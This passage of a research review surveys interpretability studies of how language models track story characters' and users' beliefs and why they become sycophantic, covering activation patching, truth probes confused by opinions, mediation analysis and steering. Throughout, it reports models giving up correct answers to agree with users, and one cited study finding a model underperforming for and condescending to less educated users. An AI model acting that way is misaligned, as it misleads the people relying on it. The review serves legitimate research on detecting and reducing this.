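The best evidence comes from an activation patch. The researchers wrote a second story in which Carla and her cup come first and all the drinks are new, so the right answer is now the first drink, "tea". They copied the activations at the last token of this story into the same place in the original. When they patched after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, as expected if the activations already contained the answer. But when they patched between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The copied activations must have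 represented "first drink", which is beer in the original story.

Other patches tested the earlier steps. Swapping the activations at the two drink words, so that each carried the other's marks, made the model name the wrong drink. Swapping the marks at the characters and objects had the same effect, as long as the researchers held the activations at the drink words fixed. Otherwise, both copies of the address change together and still match.

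So far the story involves very little theory of mind, because Carla filled the cup herself and the same lookup would answer what she poured into it. Belief matters once the researchers add a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions" and ask what Bob thinks is in the cup. The network then forms another marker, a visibility ID, at that sentence and uses it in a further lookback. This lookback seems to retrieve Carla's ordering ID, which lets the network use the facts linked to Carla when answering about Bob. However, Prakash and colleagues say that stories with only two characters aren't enough to determine exactly what it retrieves.

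They tested this by patching activations from a story in which one character could see the other into a story in which they couldn't, and checking whether the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of a drink. Patching the sentence about who can see whom worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. In the layers between, neither patch worked alone, but both together did. A lookback should produce this result, because in those layers the address and its matching copy are in different places, and changing only one breaks the match.

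The patches explain much more than a probe could, although each used only 80 stories of the same form, all of which the model had already answered correctly. They also show why it may be hard to read beliefs from activations. Before the question arrives, there may be no activation that means "Bob thinks the cup contains coffee", because the network has stored the parts of that belief and combines them only when they are needed.

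### One place for the answer, another for whose answer it is

In Prakash and colleagues' stories, a character either has the right answer or has none. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied direct conflicts between belief and reality, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They asked how a model answers "blue" when asked what Anna believes and "red" when asked what color the cup is.

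The method searches for a few directions in the activations that control the model's answer. It runs the model on two texts, copies only the components along those directions from the first run into the second, and adjusts the directions until the second run gives the first run's answer. This search found two sets of directions with different functions.

One set, the value slot, holds the colour. A slot trained on questions about Anna's belief also changed answers about the real cup, and a slot trained on questions about the real cup changed answers about her belief. These effects were 87 to 95 percent as large as the effects on the kind of question each slot was trained on. The part of the network that controls the colour therefore works in almost the same way for the colour someone believes the cup to be and the colour it really is.

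The other set, at the last token of the question, determines whose colour the model gives. Steele and colleagues call it the router. The model normally completes "The cup is" with the real colour. They pasted in router directions from another text, which described someone's belief about a different object in a different colour. The model then always answered with the colour Anna believed in, not the colour from the other text. The pasted directions must therefore have carried something like "answer from the belief", but no particular belief.

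They also removed the router's directions from ordinary runs to test whether the model uses them when nobody has pasted anything in. Removing them cut OLMo-2-7B's correct answers about Anna's belief from 96 percent to zero, while removing random directions made almost no difference. Few of the probing and steering studies described so far include such a direct test.

In one of the models, a probe on the activations at a colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the colour came from the sentence about Anna or the one about reality. The probe alone would have been misleading, because the value slot at that word encodes both kinds of colour in the same way, and the model chooses between them later, at the question.

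Steele and colleagues also compared beliefs that the text states with beliefs the model has to infer from what a character saw. A user's beliefs can likewise be stated or inferred. The model stores both kinds largely in the same value slot. In models without chat training, a slot trained on one kind controlled the other with 74 to 97 percent of its usual effect. Only inferred beliefs depend on what the character saw. When the researchers changed which of two painters a character had watched, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer about her belief in 99 percent of cases. A stated belief almost never changed when they added a sentence about who saw what.

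In a smaller test, without access to activations, GPT-4o-mini updated a character's stated beliefs sensibly. When the character believed an object was one colour and then saw it painted another, the model said she believed it was the new colour 91 percent of the time. When she didn't see it being painted, the model said she still believed it was the old colour 84 percent of the time. A human simulator needs to update beliefs in this way because the owner of the vault forms a belief by watching the footage.

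Small models lack some of these abilities. Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed the test of who saw what, mostly because they favoured whatever came last, while three with 7 billion passed. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) likewise found that accuracy on false-belief tasks rises with size in the OLMo 2 family. The evidence about models' internals comes from a few templates about colours and materials, so it is weak evidence about subtler beliefs.

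The split between slot and router suggests one way sycophancy could arise. If an assistant handled its user as these models handle Anna, the router could select the user's belief even for a plain question such as "Which element is the lightest?", and the assistant would give the user's answer. The network would still hold the right answer, and a researcher could look for the fault at the end of the question. Steele and colleagues didn't test this, and in their stories the models gave the real answer to a plain question 75 to 100 percent of the time.

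### When a feature that looks like truth is an opinion

Anyone building a direct translator has to find what the network itself represents as true, and may mistakenly find its representation of someone's opinion instead. Human labels can't rule out this mistake, as the SmartVault example showed.

Contrast-consistent search, a method that Collin Burns and colleagues developed, tries to do without labels. It gives a model the same question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and trains a probe on the two sets of activations. The probe assigns each version a probability of being true. Training minimises

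loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second is small when the probe assigns one of them a probability near one and the other a probability near zero. The method assumes that few things in a network other than truth behave this way.

Burns guessed in 2022 that language models of the time might encode only something like what a human would say is true. He thought much stronger models would also encode what they themselves take to be true, since this would help them predict text whose author knew the answers to very hard questions. If he was right about the older models, a probe could score well on ordinary questions by detecting only what a human would say, because humans usually answer those questions correctly.

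Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the loss doesn't distinguish truth from any other property that divides questions into two groups. Suppose h is 1 for questions that contain the word "banana" and 0 for all others, and a probe gives p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. The two probabilities always add up to one, so the first term of the loss is zero. One of them is always zero, so the second term is zero as well. The probe therefore achieves zero loss even though it detects only whether a question contains the word "banana".

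Whether training finds such a probe depends on which features are most prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues gave Google DeepMind's Chinchilla-70B film reviews to classify as positive or negative. When they randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt, many of the probes learned to distinguish those two words and classified the reviews no better than chance.

The next experiment replaced the random word with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everybody copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion that the review was positive or negative. The probes now predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was actually positive. A probe trained with correct labels still predicted the review's sentiment well, so that information hadn't disappeared.

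Farquhar and colleagues caution in a footnote against concluding that the probes had found a representation of Alice's belief. The prompt contains "positive" or "negative" in two places, as Alice's opinion and as the proposed answer, and a probe could produce the same results by checking whether the two words match. This is the copying explanation of sycophancy applied to a different experiment.

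In another of their experiments, the prompt contains no such word for the probe to match. Alice classifies short texts by topic and answers correctly unless the topic is a company. The prompt says she always gives the wrong answer for companies because she dislikes capitalism. On a company text that Alice had not yet classified, almost half of the probes trained with contrast-consistent search predicted the answer she would give. The probes differed only in their random starting weights. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly predicted the correct topic.

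Even here, the probes may have found a prediction of the text likely to come next, which language models are trained to make, rather than a representation of what Alice believes. The prompt describes what Alice *says*, and someone who gives wrong answers out of dislike for capitalism presumably knows the right ones. This matters for sycophancy because a model could predict that a conversation will continue with agreement without representing what the user believes.

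### How many such features there are

Burns thought that other truth-like features were a manageable problem. It is useful for a model to represent whether a statement is true and whether a person would call it true, but there is little use in representing whether Bill Gates would call it true unless the prompt mentions him. If only a few such features are consistently active, researchers could list them all and then work out which is which. He imagined that this would take one to three bits of further information, enough to choose among two to eight candidates, and thought that even a thousand might be manageable.

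He suggested separating the model's belief from a human's by using questions that people can't answer. On those questions, a feature for human opinion should give a probability of about 50 percent, while a feature for a strong model's own belief should give one closer to 0 or 100 percent.

Farquhar and colleagues disagree that the list of truth-like features would be short. Language models can represent many features, and representing superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps them predict internet text. Each of these sets of beliefs can be consistent, so more consistency tests wouldn't exclude them. Farquhar and colleagues also cite the related objection that a model able to role-play many characters may contain many truth-like features for a search to find.

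The work on lookbacks and routers suggests that counting stored features may be the wrong approach. If a network assembles a character's belief when a question requires it, and puts the result in the same slot whoever the character is, it can represent thousands of people's opinions without a separate feature for each. Few would be active at once, as Burns expected, but which ones were active would depend on the prompt. Because the user is always part of the prompt in a chat, a feature for what *this user* believes is among the most likely to be active and to be mistaken for one that represents truth.

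Burns's test would also be hard to apply to the vault example. The owner was 98 percent sure that the diamond was safe, so confidence would not distinguish a feature for the owner's belief from one for the truth. Researchers would have to identify the features using questions on which people are undecided, then assume that those features mean the same thing when people are fooled.

### Characters and users

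Nearly all of this evidence concerns characters in stories, and it is risky to assume that models represent users' beliefs the same way. One difference is that a narrator tells the model what a character missed, while users seldom say what they haven't seen, so the model has to estimate it from what they write.

The stories also tell the model what is true. Zhu and colleagues treat the all-seeing reader's belief as the model's own, but the model gets both that belief and Noor's from the same few sentences. In the helium case, only the user's belief comes from the conversation, and the right answer comes from training. A model that is good at separating two colours in a text may still be poor at telling what a user thinks from what it learned in training. Researchers have patched activations to trace the effect of users' opinions, but the users had mostly stated those opinions, so the model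 didn't have to infer them.

Finally, the researchers in these experiments usually ask the model what the character believes or has done, whereas users ask about things like helium or flights. Van Duijn and colleagues think models might apply what they know about other minds only when a prompt looks like a theory-of-mind problem. *BASIS* (2026), a benchmark of how well models help users whose beliefs may be mistaken, found that models generally gave better solutions when told to infer the user's beliefs first. This suggests that they can often infer more about a user than they use unprompted. But the benchmark measured only replies, and a model could solve a task without understanding what the user believed.

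Van Duijn and colleagues propose an experiment in which researchers change a model's representation of another player's beliefs while the two play Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which good moves depend on what the other player knows. The researchers would not ask the model any questions about beliefs. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no one who has run this experiment.

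## Whether the user's stated opinion or expertise drives the sycophantic answer

A user's stated opinion is easier to study than a story character's belief, because a researcher can add one sentence to a question and count how many answers change. The researcher can also attribute the opinion to somebody else, or describe the user as a professor. Comparing these versions shows which part of the message affects the answer. To find out whether the effect passes through the model's internal representation of the user, the researcher also has to intervene on the activations.

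### Measuring how much passes through one representation

Causal mediation analysis estimates how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable, called a mediator. Here the cause is the user's added opinion, the outcome is accuracy, and the suspected mediator is a representation inside the network. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 80 percent of questions correctly, but only 30 percent when the user adds a wrong opinion. The researcher leaves the opinion in the prompt but replaces one representation with the one from the run without the opinion, and accuracy recovers to 70 percent.

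total effect = 80 − 30 = 50 points

effect removed by the patch = 70 − 30 = 40 points

share through the representation = 40 / 50 = 80 percent

The other 10 points reach the answer by some other route.

Patching in the opposite direction can give a different share. Suppose the researcher takes the same representation from the run with the opinion, inserts it into the run without one, and accuracy falls from 80 to 55 percent. The share is now 25/50, or 50 percent. This could happen if some answers become wrong only when two representations are both corrupted. Restoring either one would then correct the answer, but corrupting only one wouldn't make it wrong.

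The share of lost accuracy that patching restores also depends on where the researcher patches. At the last layer, the activations at the final token determine the answer, so replacing all of them restores accuracy completely, whatever caused the mistake. A large share is therefore evidence for a user model only if the researcher has independent reasons to think that the patched representation is about the user. Many studies of sycophancy instead find a direction by comparing sycophantic replies with non-sycophantic ones. Changing that direction changes a tendency to agree, which might have many causes.

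### Answers that change with a biography

Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, gave models short biographies of imaginary users followed by questions, many of them about politics and other matters of opinion. The models' answers leaned towards the views one would expect from the biography. When the biography described somebody with little education, the models also answered factual questions less accurately.

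An early test of whether models tailor answers to a user's inferred beliefs gave them a biography that stated the user's politics but not their view on the question. The test is imperfect because a conservative-sounding biography makes conservative answers a more likely continuation, whether or not the model represents the user.

In 2026 Hassani and colleagues reused the opinion questions and found that users' stated beliefs still shifted the answers of all three open models they tested. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) tested accuracy again, in GPT-4, Claude and Llama 3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions, all three did significantly worse for less educated users than in the control condition. On science questions Claude again did significantly worse for less educated users, while GPT-4's small decline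 could have been due to chance. Claude also wrote to less educated users in mock dialect or a similarly condescending manner 43.74 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for highly educated users.

The biography doesn't suggest a wrong answer, so these drops in accuracy must come from the description of the user. The model may infer that a less educated person holds the popular misconception and answer accordingly. It may also have simplified its answers until they were wrong, or declined to answer, as Claude did on some topics for less educated users from Iran or Russia. Counting how many of the extra errors were the popular misconception would help separate these explanations. The models are more than two years old, so the result shows that the effect can occur, but not how large it is in current assistants.

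### Beginners and experts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, varied the user's opinion and expertise separately. They tested seven open models of similar size on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects. They put a wrong opinion from the user before some questions, such as "I believe the right answer is B", choosing the wrong letter at random. In other versions, the user also claimed beginner, intermediate or expert knowledge of the subject.

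With the opinion alone, the models chose the user's letter 63.7 percent of the time on average, ranging from 46.6 percent in the most resistant model to 95.1 percent in the least resistant. These figures include questions the model would have got wrong in the same way without the opinion. A model guessing among four options would match the user 25 percent of the time, so the opinion's own effect is smaller than these figures, though still large.

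The claimed expertise made little difference. Another version attributed the opinion to someone else with the same credentials, with "they believe" instead of "I believe". The models then agreed less often, by 14 to 19 percentage points on average, depending on the level of expertise. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the wrong opinion in the four models trained to follow instructions.

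| Model | User, beginner | User, expert | Third party, beginner | Third party, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43 | 40 | 23 | 34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 46 | 24 | 35 |
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 62 | 40 | 45 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 78 | 78 | 51 | 61 |

Copying can't explain the gap between the user and the third party, because the same letter appears in both prompts. Expertise hardly matters when the user has it, but the table shows that agreement rises by 6 to 11 points when a third party has it. The other three models, which had no instruction training, showed no consistent rise for third-party experts. One of them, Pythia, did agree with expert users 7 points more often than with beginners.

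If the models treated the user's opinion as evidence, the user's expertise should matter a lot. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gives its own answer a 70 percent chance of being right and the user's answer 10 percent. An expert who is right 90 percent of the time, and whose mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, is 27 times (0.9/0.033) as likely to give the user's answer when that answer is right as when the model's is. For a beginner who is right 40 percent of the time, the ratio is only 2 (0.4/0.2).

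odds of the expert's answer over the model's = (10/70) × 27 ≈ 3.9

odds of the beginner's answer over the model's = (10/70) × 2 ≈ 0.3

The model should change its answer for an expert and keep it for a beginner, but the models followed beginners as readily as experts. A cautious model might discount claims of expertise because anyone can make them, but people have little reason to lie about being beginners.

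### Where the opinion takes effect

To find out when the opinion starts to affect the answer, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens. This technique takes the activations at some intermediate layer and passes them directly through the network's output step, which shows the answer the network would give if it stopped there. They turned the scores for the four letters into a number between 0 and 1:

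decision score of a letter = (its score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

In Llama, which has 32 layers, neither the correct answer nor the user's had a clear lead in the first ten. The correct answer pulled ahead from about layer 16 when the user gave no opinion, but when the user gave one, their answer pulled ahead instead and its lead was established by about layer 19. In Qwen, the turning point came at layer 22 of 28. Wang and colleagues stress that the correct answer never gained a strong lead in the runs with an opinion, so the user's answer doesn't seem to replace a correct one that the network had already reached. However, the logit lens only detects information that the output step can already read, so the right answer might be present in another form.

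They also measured how much the opinion changed the whole distribution of predicted words. The change was largest in the last few layers, though they put Llama's peak at layer 23 in one place and layer 32 in another.

Replacing Llama's layer 32 activations with those from the run without an opinion cut its agreement by 36 percent. The reverse patch raised agreement to 47 percent in runs where the user had stated no opinion, about the same rate as when users stated both an opinion and their expertise.

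These effects are large in both directions, but layer 32 is Llama's last layer. By that point the activations would contain little more than the decision to say "B", so patching them would change the answer regardless of what had caused that decision. A patch around layers 16 to 19, the location suggested by the logit lens, would have been a better test. Even that patch would carry over the letter along with the opinion, so this part of the study didn't intervene on a representation of the user specifically.

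### Whether the network encodes expertise

Wang and colleagues say expertise has a small effect because models don't encode it. They took activations from Llama's last layer for beginners, intermediates, experts and users with no stated expertise, and plotted them using principal component analysis, which keeps the few directions along which the data vary most. The activations for users with no stated expertise formed a separate cluster, while those for the other three groups overlapped. The average activations for beginners and experts had a cosine similarity of 0.903, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

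This is weak evidence that the information is missing. The prompts for beginners, intermediates and experts all begin with an extra sentence about the user that the opinion-only prompts lack, and this difference probably accounts for most of the variation in the plot. A property can be easy to read and still account for very little of the variation. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026), the direction that best separated sycophantic replies from others in Gemma-3-12B did so cleanly but accounted for 0.1 percent of the variance.

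The cosine similarities have a similar weakness, because they measure angle and ignore distance. The opinion-only group's similarity to the other groups was between −0.955 and −0.998, which suggests that the researchers had subtracted the overall average first. After that subtraction, a group far from the others is on one side of zero and the rest are on the other. For example, if the distant group were at −3 on a line and the levels of expertise were at 0.5, 1 and 1.5, every pair of levels would have a similarity of exactly 1, although the expert would be three times as far from zero as the beginner.

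The last layer is also a poor place to look, because the network is about to output a letter and no longer needs most of what it computed about the user. Wang and colleagues didn't train a probe at any layer. A probe would almost certainly succeed, since the words "novice" and "authority" are in the prompt, but a word counter would do just as well, as with the dashboard's education probes. The behaviour in the table above is better evidence. The model's agreement with third parties changes with their expertise, so the network must represent the difference between a beginner and an expert at some point.

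It is unclear why an attribute that the network can represent, and that changed how the dashboard's chatbot explained DNA, has so little effect on whether the model accepts the user's answer. Training may be part of the reason. If evaluators preferred agreeable replies to users of every kind, the model would learn to agree with users regardless of their credentials, while still learning from ordinary text that professors are worth listening to. Expertise might also have two effects that cancel out, if experts' opinions are better evidence but experts also seem more willing to hear a correction. No one has tested either explanation on these models.

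A direct test would be to find a direction for the user's expertise using conversations where the user gives no opinion, then steer along it in conversations where the user gives one. If the reading level of the replies changed but the network agreed with the user just as often, it would be using the user's expertise to decide how to explain things but not to weigh claims.

### Experts who are not the user

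In other experiments, a third party's rank had a much larger effect. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) added hints such as "A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B" after questions from a medical licensing exam. Without a hint, the three models tested answered about 60 percent correctly. With a wrong hint from the physician, accuracy fell to 15 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, 29 percent in Qwen3 8B and 34 percent in Gemma 2 9B. The same hint from a first-year medical student had almost no effect, and the effects of intermediate ranks were in between.

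Joswin and colleagues point out that they placed the hint after the question, whereas Wang and colleagues placed the opinion before it. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), moving an authority's claim from the start of the prompt to the end raised agreement in all five models tested, by up to 9.9 points. But order can't be the whole explanation, because a third party's expertise also mattered in Wang and colleagues' own prompts, where the opinion came first. It also seems to matter whether the expert is the user. The wording of a claim has an effect too. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which explanations, the source's authority and stated confidence all affected how readily models gave way.

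Joswin and colleagues describe the physician's effect as erasing the model's knowledge. They trained probes on runs without a hint to read the letter of the correct answer from activations, and the probes scored above 0.9 on those runs. When the hint changed Gemma's answer, the same probes scored about 0.05 in the late layers, well below the 0.25 expected from guessing.

A score that far below chance shows the probes were systematically reading the hinted letter. They may have learned to detect the letter the model was about to output, which in training was usually the correct one. If so, the network could still represent the right answer elsewhere. One of the paper's examples supports this. When Gemma was asked to reason aloud about a diabetic patient, it correctly worked out that bicarbonate would be low, then chose the physician's option of high bicarbonate.

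For each question, the researchers also subtracted the activations without a hint from those with the physician's hint. Adding this difference to the run without a hint reproduced 63 to 82 percent of the changed answers. Adding the average difference over all questions reproduced at most 7 percent, no better than a random vector. If the hint worked through a general signal to trust this person, the average should have reproduced many of the changed answers too. The difference for a single question probably includes the hinted answer, so these patches intervened on the content of a third party's hint, not on a representation of the user.

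### Separating evidence from deference

If a third party's opinion also changes a model's answer, only part of the user's influence can come from the opinion being the user's. *BASIL* measures that part by comparing three prompts. The first gives no opinion, the second says that a named third party predicts some outcome, and the third replaces the name with "I". Across the tasks, the models stated probabilities for how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether an action was acceptable in a given culture.

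The study measures each shift in log-odds:

log-odds = log(p / (1 − p))

user effect = log-odds with the user's opinion − log-odds with the third party's

The table gives the average shift at each step. A shift of 0.1 moves a probability of 50 percent to about 52.5 percent.

| Model | From no opinion to a third party's | From the third party's to the user's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
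| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |

The user's opinion had more effect than a stranger's in every model, but the size of the difference varied widely. Starting from 50 percent, GPT-4o mini would move to 58 percent for a stranger's opinion and 60 percent for the user's, so most of its shift is what any person's opinion would produce. The two small Llama models moved slightly away from the stranger's opinion and a long way towards the user's, which looks much more like deference.

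Subtracting the third party's effect from the user's measures sycophancy imperfectly. *BASIL* itself notes that someone who cites only one outside opinion may be hinting that they share it, so the third party's effect could include some sycophancy, and the subtraction would understate the total. It could instead overstate sycophancy if the user is better evidence than a stranger, for instance because they took part in the conversation whose ending they are predicting. The user effect also depends on wording, rising from 0.62 to 0.86 in a small test on Llama 3.2 3B when "is pretty sure" replaced "believes".

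Deferring to the user can move a model closer to the right probability, even when the model has no good reason to defer. The study also asked each model how likely the evidence was under each outcome, then used Bayes' rule to calculate what its final probability should have been. The user's opinion usually increased the error when a model had already overreacted to the evidence, but brought the model closer to the correct probability when it had underreacted.

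*BASIL* examines only replies, but Kumar and Chopra (2026) made a similar comparison inside the network in *Authority Bias in Language Models*. They introduced the same wrong answer with either "According to the verified source, the answer is" or "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is". In seven of eight models, citing the verified source changed between 45 and 88 percent of the answers that had been correct, and in most it had more effect than the user's claim of expertise. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the newest models tested, became no more likely to give the wrong answer with either phrase.

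For each kind of endorsement, they found a direction by subtracting the average activations without the endorsement from those with it. They then removed the part of the activations that lay along that direction:

new activations = activations − (activations · direction) × direction

As a control, they also removed a direction for the model's assistant persona. The table shows by how many percentage points each removal lowered Qwen3.5's agreement with the wrong answer.

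| Direction removed | Source endorsed the answer | User endorsed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 70 | 17 |
| User | 11 | 42 |
| Assistant persona | 0 | 0 |

Two other models, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3.1, showed the same pattern. In a fourth, OLMo 2, removing the assistant direction reduced agreement with the source about as much as removing the source direction did, so Kumar and Chopra drew no causal conclusion about that model. They also built a direction from the difference between source and user endorsements. With the prompt unchanged, pushing activations along this direction towards the source made the models more likely to accept the wrong answer, and pushing towards the user made them less likely to.

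Shapira, Cheng and Orgad propose that sycophancy is ordinary updating on the context. If one process handled all claims alike, removing the source direction should have reduced agreement with users about as much as with sources. The overlap of 11 to 17 points is consistent with a partly shared process, but most of the effect depends on who endorsed the answer.

Of these interventions, Kumar and Chopra's comes closest to targeting a representation of the user, but it removed only a direction that reflects a self-described expert's confident endorsement of an answer. This direction doesn't isolate the user's expertise or belief, and the two endorsements also differ in wording, with "verified" in one and "pretty sure" in the other. The researchers repeated the last test with other wordings and positions so that the result wouldn't depend on a single prompt.

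### Swapping the stated belief in and out

Hassani and colleagues come closest to the mediation analysis described earlier. They paired each question with a version that omits the user's belief, then swapped the activations of individual components between the two. A component counted only if swapping in one direction reduced the push toward the user's belief and swapping in the other created it, with both effects stronger than those of a control component of the same type. The components that passed were all in the upper half of the network and included 8 attention heads in OLMoE, 10 in Qwen1.5-MoE and 13 in Granite. Some of these heads also attended particularly to the words of the user's opinion, so they may carry it to the place where the model chooses its answer.

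The researchers then computed a belief direction at these components. They held the supplied answer fixed and made each option agree with the user equally often, so the direction doesn't just encode an answer's letter. Subtracting it in proportion to its strength in each activation removed 77 percent of the push in OLMoE, 87 percent in Qwen and 60 percent in Granite. Subtracting a fixed amount removed only 31 to 42 percent and badly damaged the models' arithmetic. Telling the models to be objective increased the push in all three.

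The 87 percent isn't quite the same quantity as the share in the worked example, though the two are similar. Hassani and colleagues tried subtracting up to ten times the belief component and kept the settings that worked best, so some of the reduction may come from reversing the component rather than just removing it. They also edited only the token where the model gives its answer. By that point, the direction could contain the model's lean towards agreeing as well as the information that the user holds a belief. Repeating the test with a belief held by a third party would show whether the direction has anything to do with the user.

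### Directions for giving in

Several other studies intervened only on a tendency to agree. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked two small models questions, then had the user reply "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", which expresses doubt without proposing another answer. Gemma-3-4B abandoned 40.7 percent of its correct answers, and Llama-3.2-3B abandoned 51.7 percent.

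Genadi and colleagues trained probes to separate conversations in which the model gave in from those in which it held firm. A probe on the activations at layer 15 of Gemma was 99.6 percent accurate, but steering along such directions had unreliable effects. Steering a few attention heads in the middle layers worked better, reducing the sycophancy rate to 34.4 percent in Gemma and 25.0 percent in Llama. Steering the heads in a random direction also reduced Llama's rate, to 42.7 percent, so some of Llama's improvement comes from disturbing the heads in any direction.

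These heads attended mainly to the user's objection and to the model's own apologies, such as "You are absolutely correct to question me!" The probes may be picking up only on wording, since a word counter could also separate replies that open with an apology from those that begin "I understand your doubt, but actually". Steering along the direction affects whether the model gives in, but this doesn't show whether the model represented anything about the person who objected.

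Genadi and colleagues also compared their direction with a truthfulness direction that other researchers had found. Steering towards truthfulness made both the first and second answers more accurate but hardly changed how often the model gave in.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* tests whether agreeing with a wrong user and agreeing with a right one use the same mechanism. It computes separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and exaggerated praise, using arithmetic and simple factual questions that the model reliably answered correctly. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, but the similarity had fallen to 0.07 by layer 25. The direction for praise was distinct from both throughout the layers.

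Steering with each direction mostly changed only the corresponding behaviour. On TruthfulQA questions with users' guesses attached, steering against sycophantic agreement reduced it by 4.5 percentage points, from 49.8 percent, while genuine agreement changed by only 0.2 points. The reduction was small here but much larger on the simpler questions.

The two kinds of agreement differ by definition in whether the user's claim is true, so the network may separate them simply by representing that the claim is false. That would still be informative, because the activations would contain information about the error even when the reply endorses the claim. The direction for sycophantic agreement would then combine the model's agreement and the claim's falsehood, neither of which describes the user.

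Baez and colleagues instead divided sycophancy into giving way on facts and giving way on opinions. In their conversations, the model first corrects a false claim or declines to take sides, and the user then pushes back. In Gemma-3-12B, the steering directions for the two kinds had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each direction could control the other behaviour about as well as its own. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity was −0.11. Steering Llama with the opinion direction changed how often it gave way on opinions by 59 points, while steering with the factual direction changed it by 19 points.

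The Llama result doesn't rule out a single representation of the user's beliefs that drives every kind of sycophancy, though if there were one, Llama's results would probably be closer to Gemma's. These directions also come from comparing replies that gave in with replies that didn't, and two tendencies to agree can differ even when both respond to the same representation.

### Reasoning that turns towards the user

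Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, which gives researchers another place to intervene. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) looked for individual sentences in this working that commit the model to agreeing with the user. In one conversation, the user mentions that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, then asks which events happen at the boundaries of tectonic plates and suggests tidal waves and sedimentation. The model at first favours the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, at odds of about 220 to 1. It then writes that, given what happened to the user's village, it is leaning towards tidal waves and sedimentation, and the odds shift to 11 to 1 against the correct answer.

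To measure what a sentence contributes, Duszenko had the model finish its reasoning 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it:

importance = accuracy from before the sentence − accuracy from after it

A sentence that lowered accuracy by at least 50 points counted as a sycophantic anchor. In the Llama-based model, 87 percent of the sycophantic answers contained at least one. Only 13 percent of the correct answers contained a sentence that raised accuracy by that much.

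Duszenko then trained probes to recognise anchors from activations at the end of each sentence, and compared them with a classifier given only the words. The table shows their balanced accuracy with a lower threshold of 20 points.

| Model | Probe | Words only |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.9 | 76.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.0 | 74.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 75.2 | 72.3 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2 | 75.9 |

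The probes clearly beat the text floor only in the Llama-based model. In Falcon, the text alone predicts better than the probes do. Duszenko suggests that Falcon, which combines the usual attention layers with a second design called Mamba, keeps the relevant information in a different kind of component that the probes didn't read. That is possible, but the Falcon probes scored exactly 50 percent at several layers, which may just mean they failed to learn anything there.

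Probes at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, were 55 to 68 percent accurate, compared with 73 to 78 percent at the anchor. Duszenko concludes that agreement builds up as the model reasons and that the prompt doesn't settle it. The models in Wang and colleagues' experiments had to answer with a single letter, so agreement couldn't build up through written reasoning.

Duszenko intervened on the text, not the activations, so the experiment can't locate a user model. It does show a model explicitly using something about the user as a reason to change its answer. The word "user" was ten times as common in sycophantic anchors as in the sentences that committed the model to a correct answer. To test whether the wrong answer in the tsunami case depended on the village being connected to the user, a researcher could change the sentence to refer to a village in the news and let the model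 continue.

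## Assumptions about what the user wants

A person who asks "does my outfit look OK?" hasn't given an opinion of the outfit, but a listener can often guess what they hope to hear. The example comes from *Verbalizing LLMs' Assumptions to Reduce Sycophancy*, an early version of Cheng and colleagues' work on getting models to state their assumptions. A language model could please this person by representing what they hope to hear, without representing what they think of the outfit.

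Descriptions of sycophancy usually combine what users want with what they believe. *Ask Don't Tell*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes chatbots that favour "assumed user preferences and beliefs", and reports that the phrasing of a message affects how sycophantic they are. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) singles out social sycophancy, the excessive protection of the image users want to have of themselves. Its benchmark checks replies for validation (comforting or affirming the user), indirectness (hedged suggestions instead of clear statements) and framing (accepting a questionable premise).

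These checks rate each reply by itself. A warm reply to a grieving user counts as validation even if it is what the user needs. To find out whether the model's assumptions about what the user wants affected its reply, a researcher has to change those assumptions and compare the replies.

### Asking models what they assume

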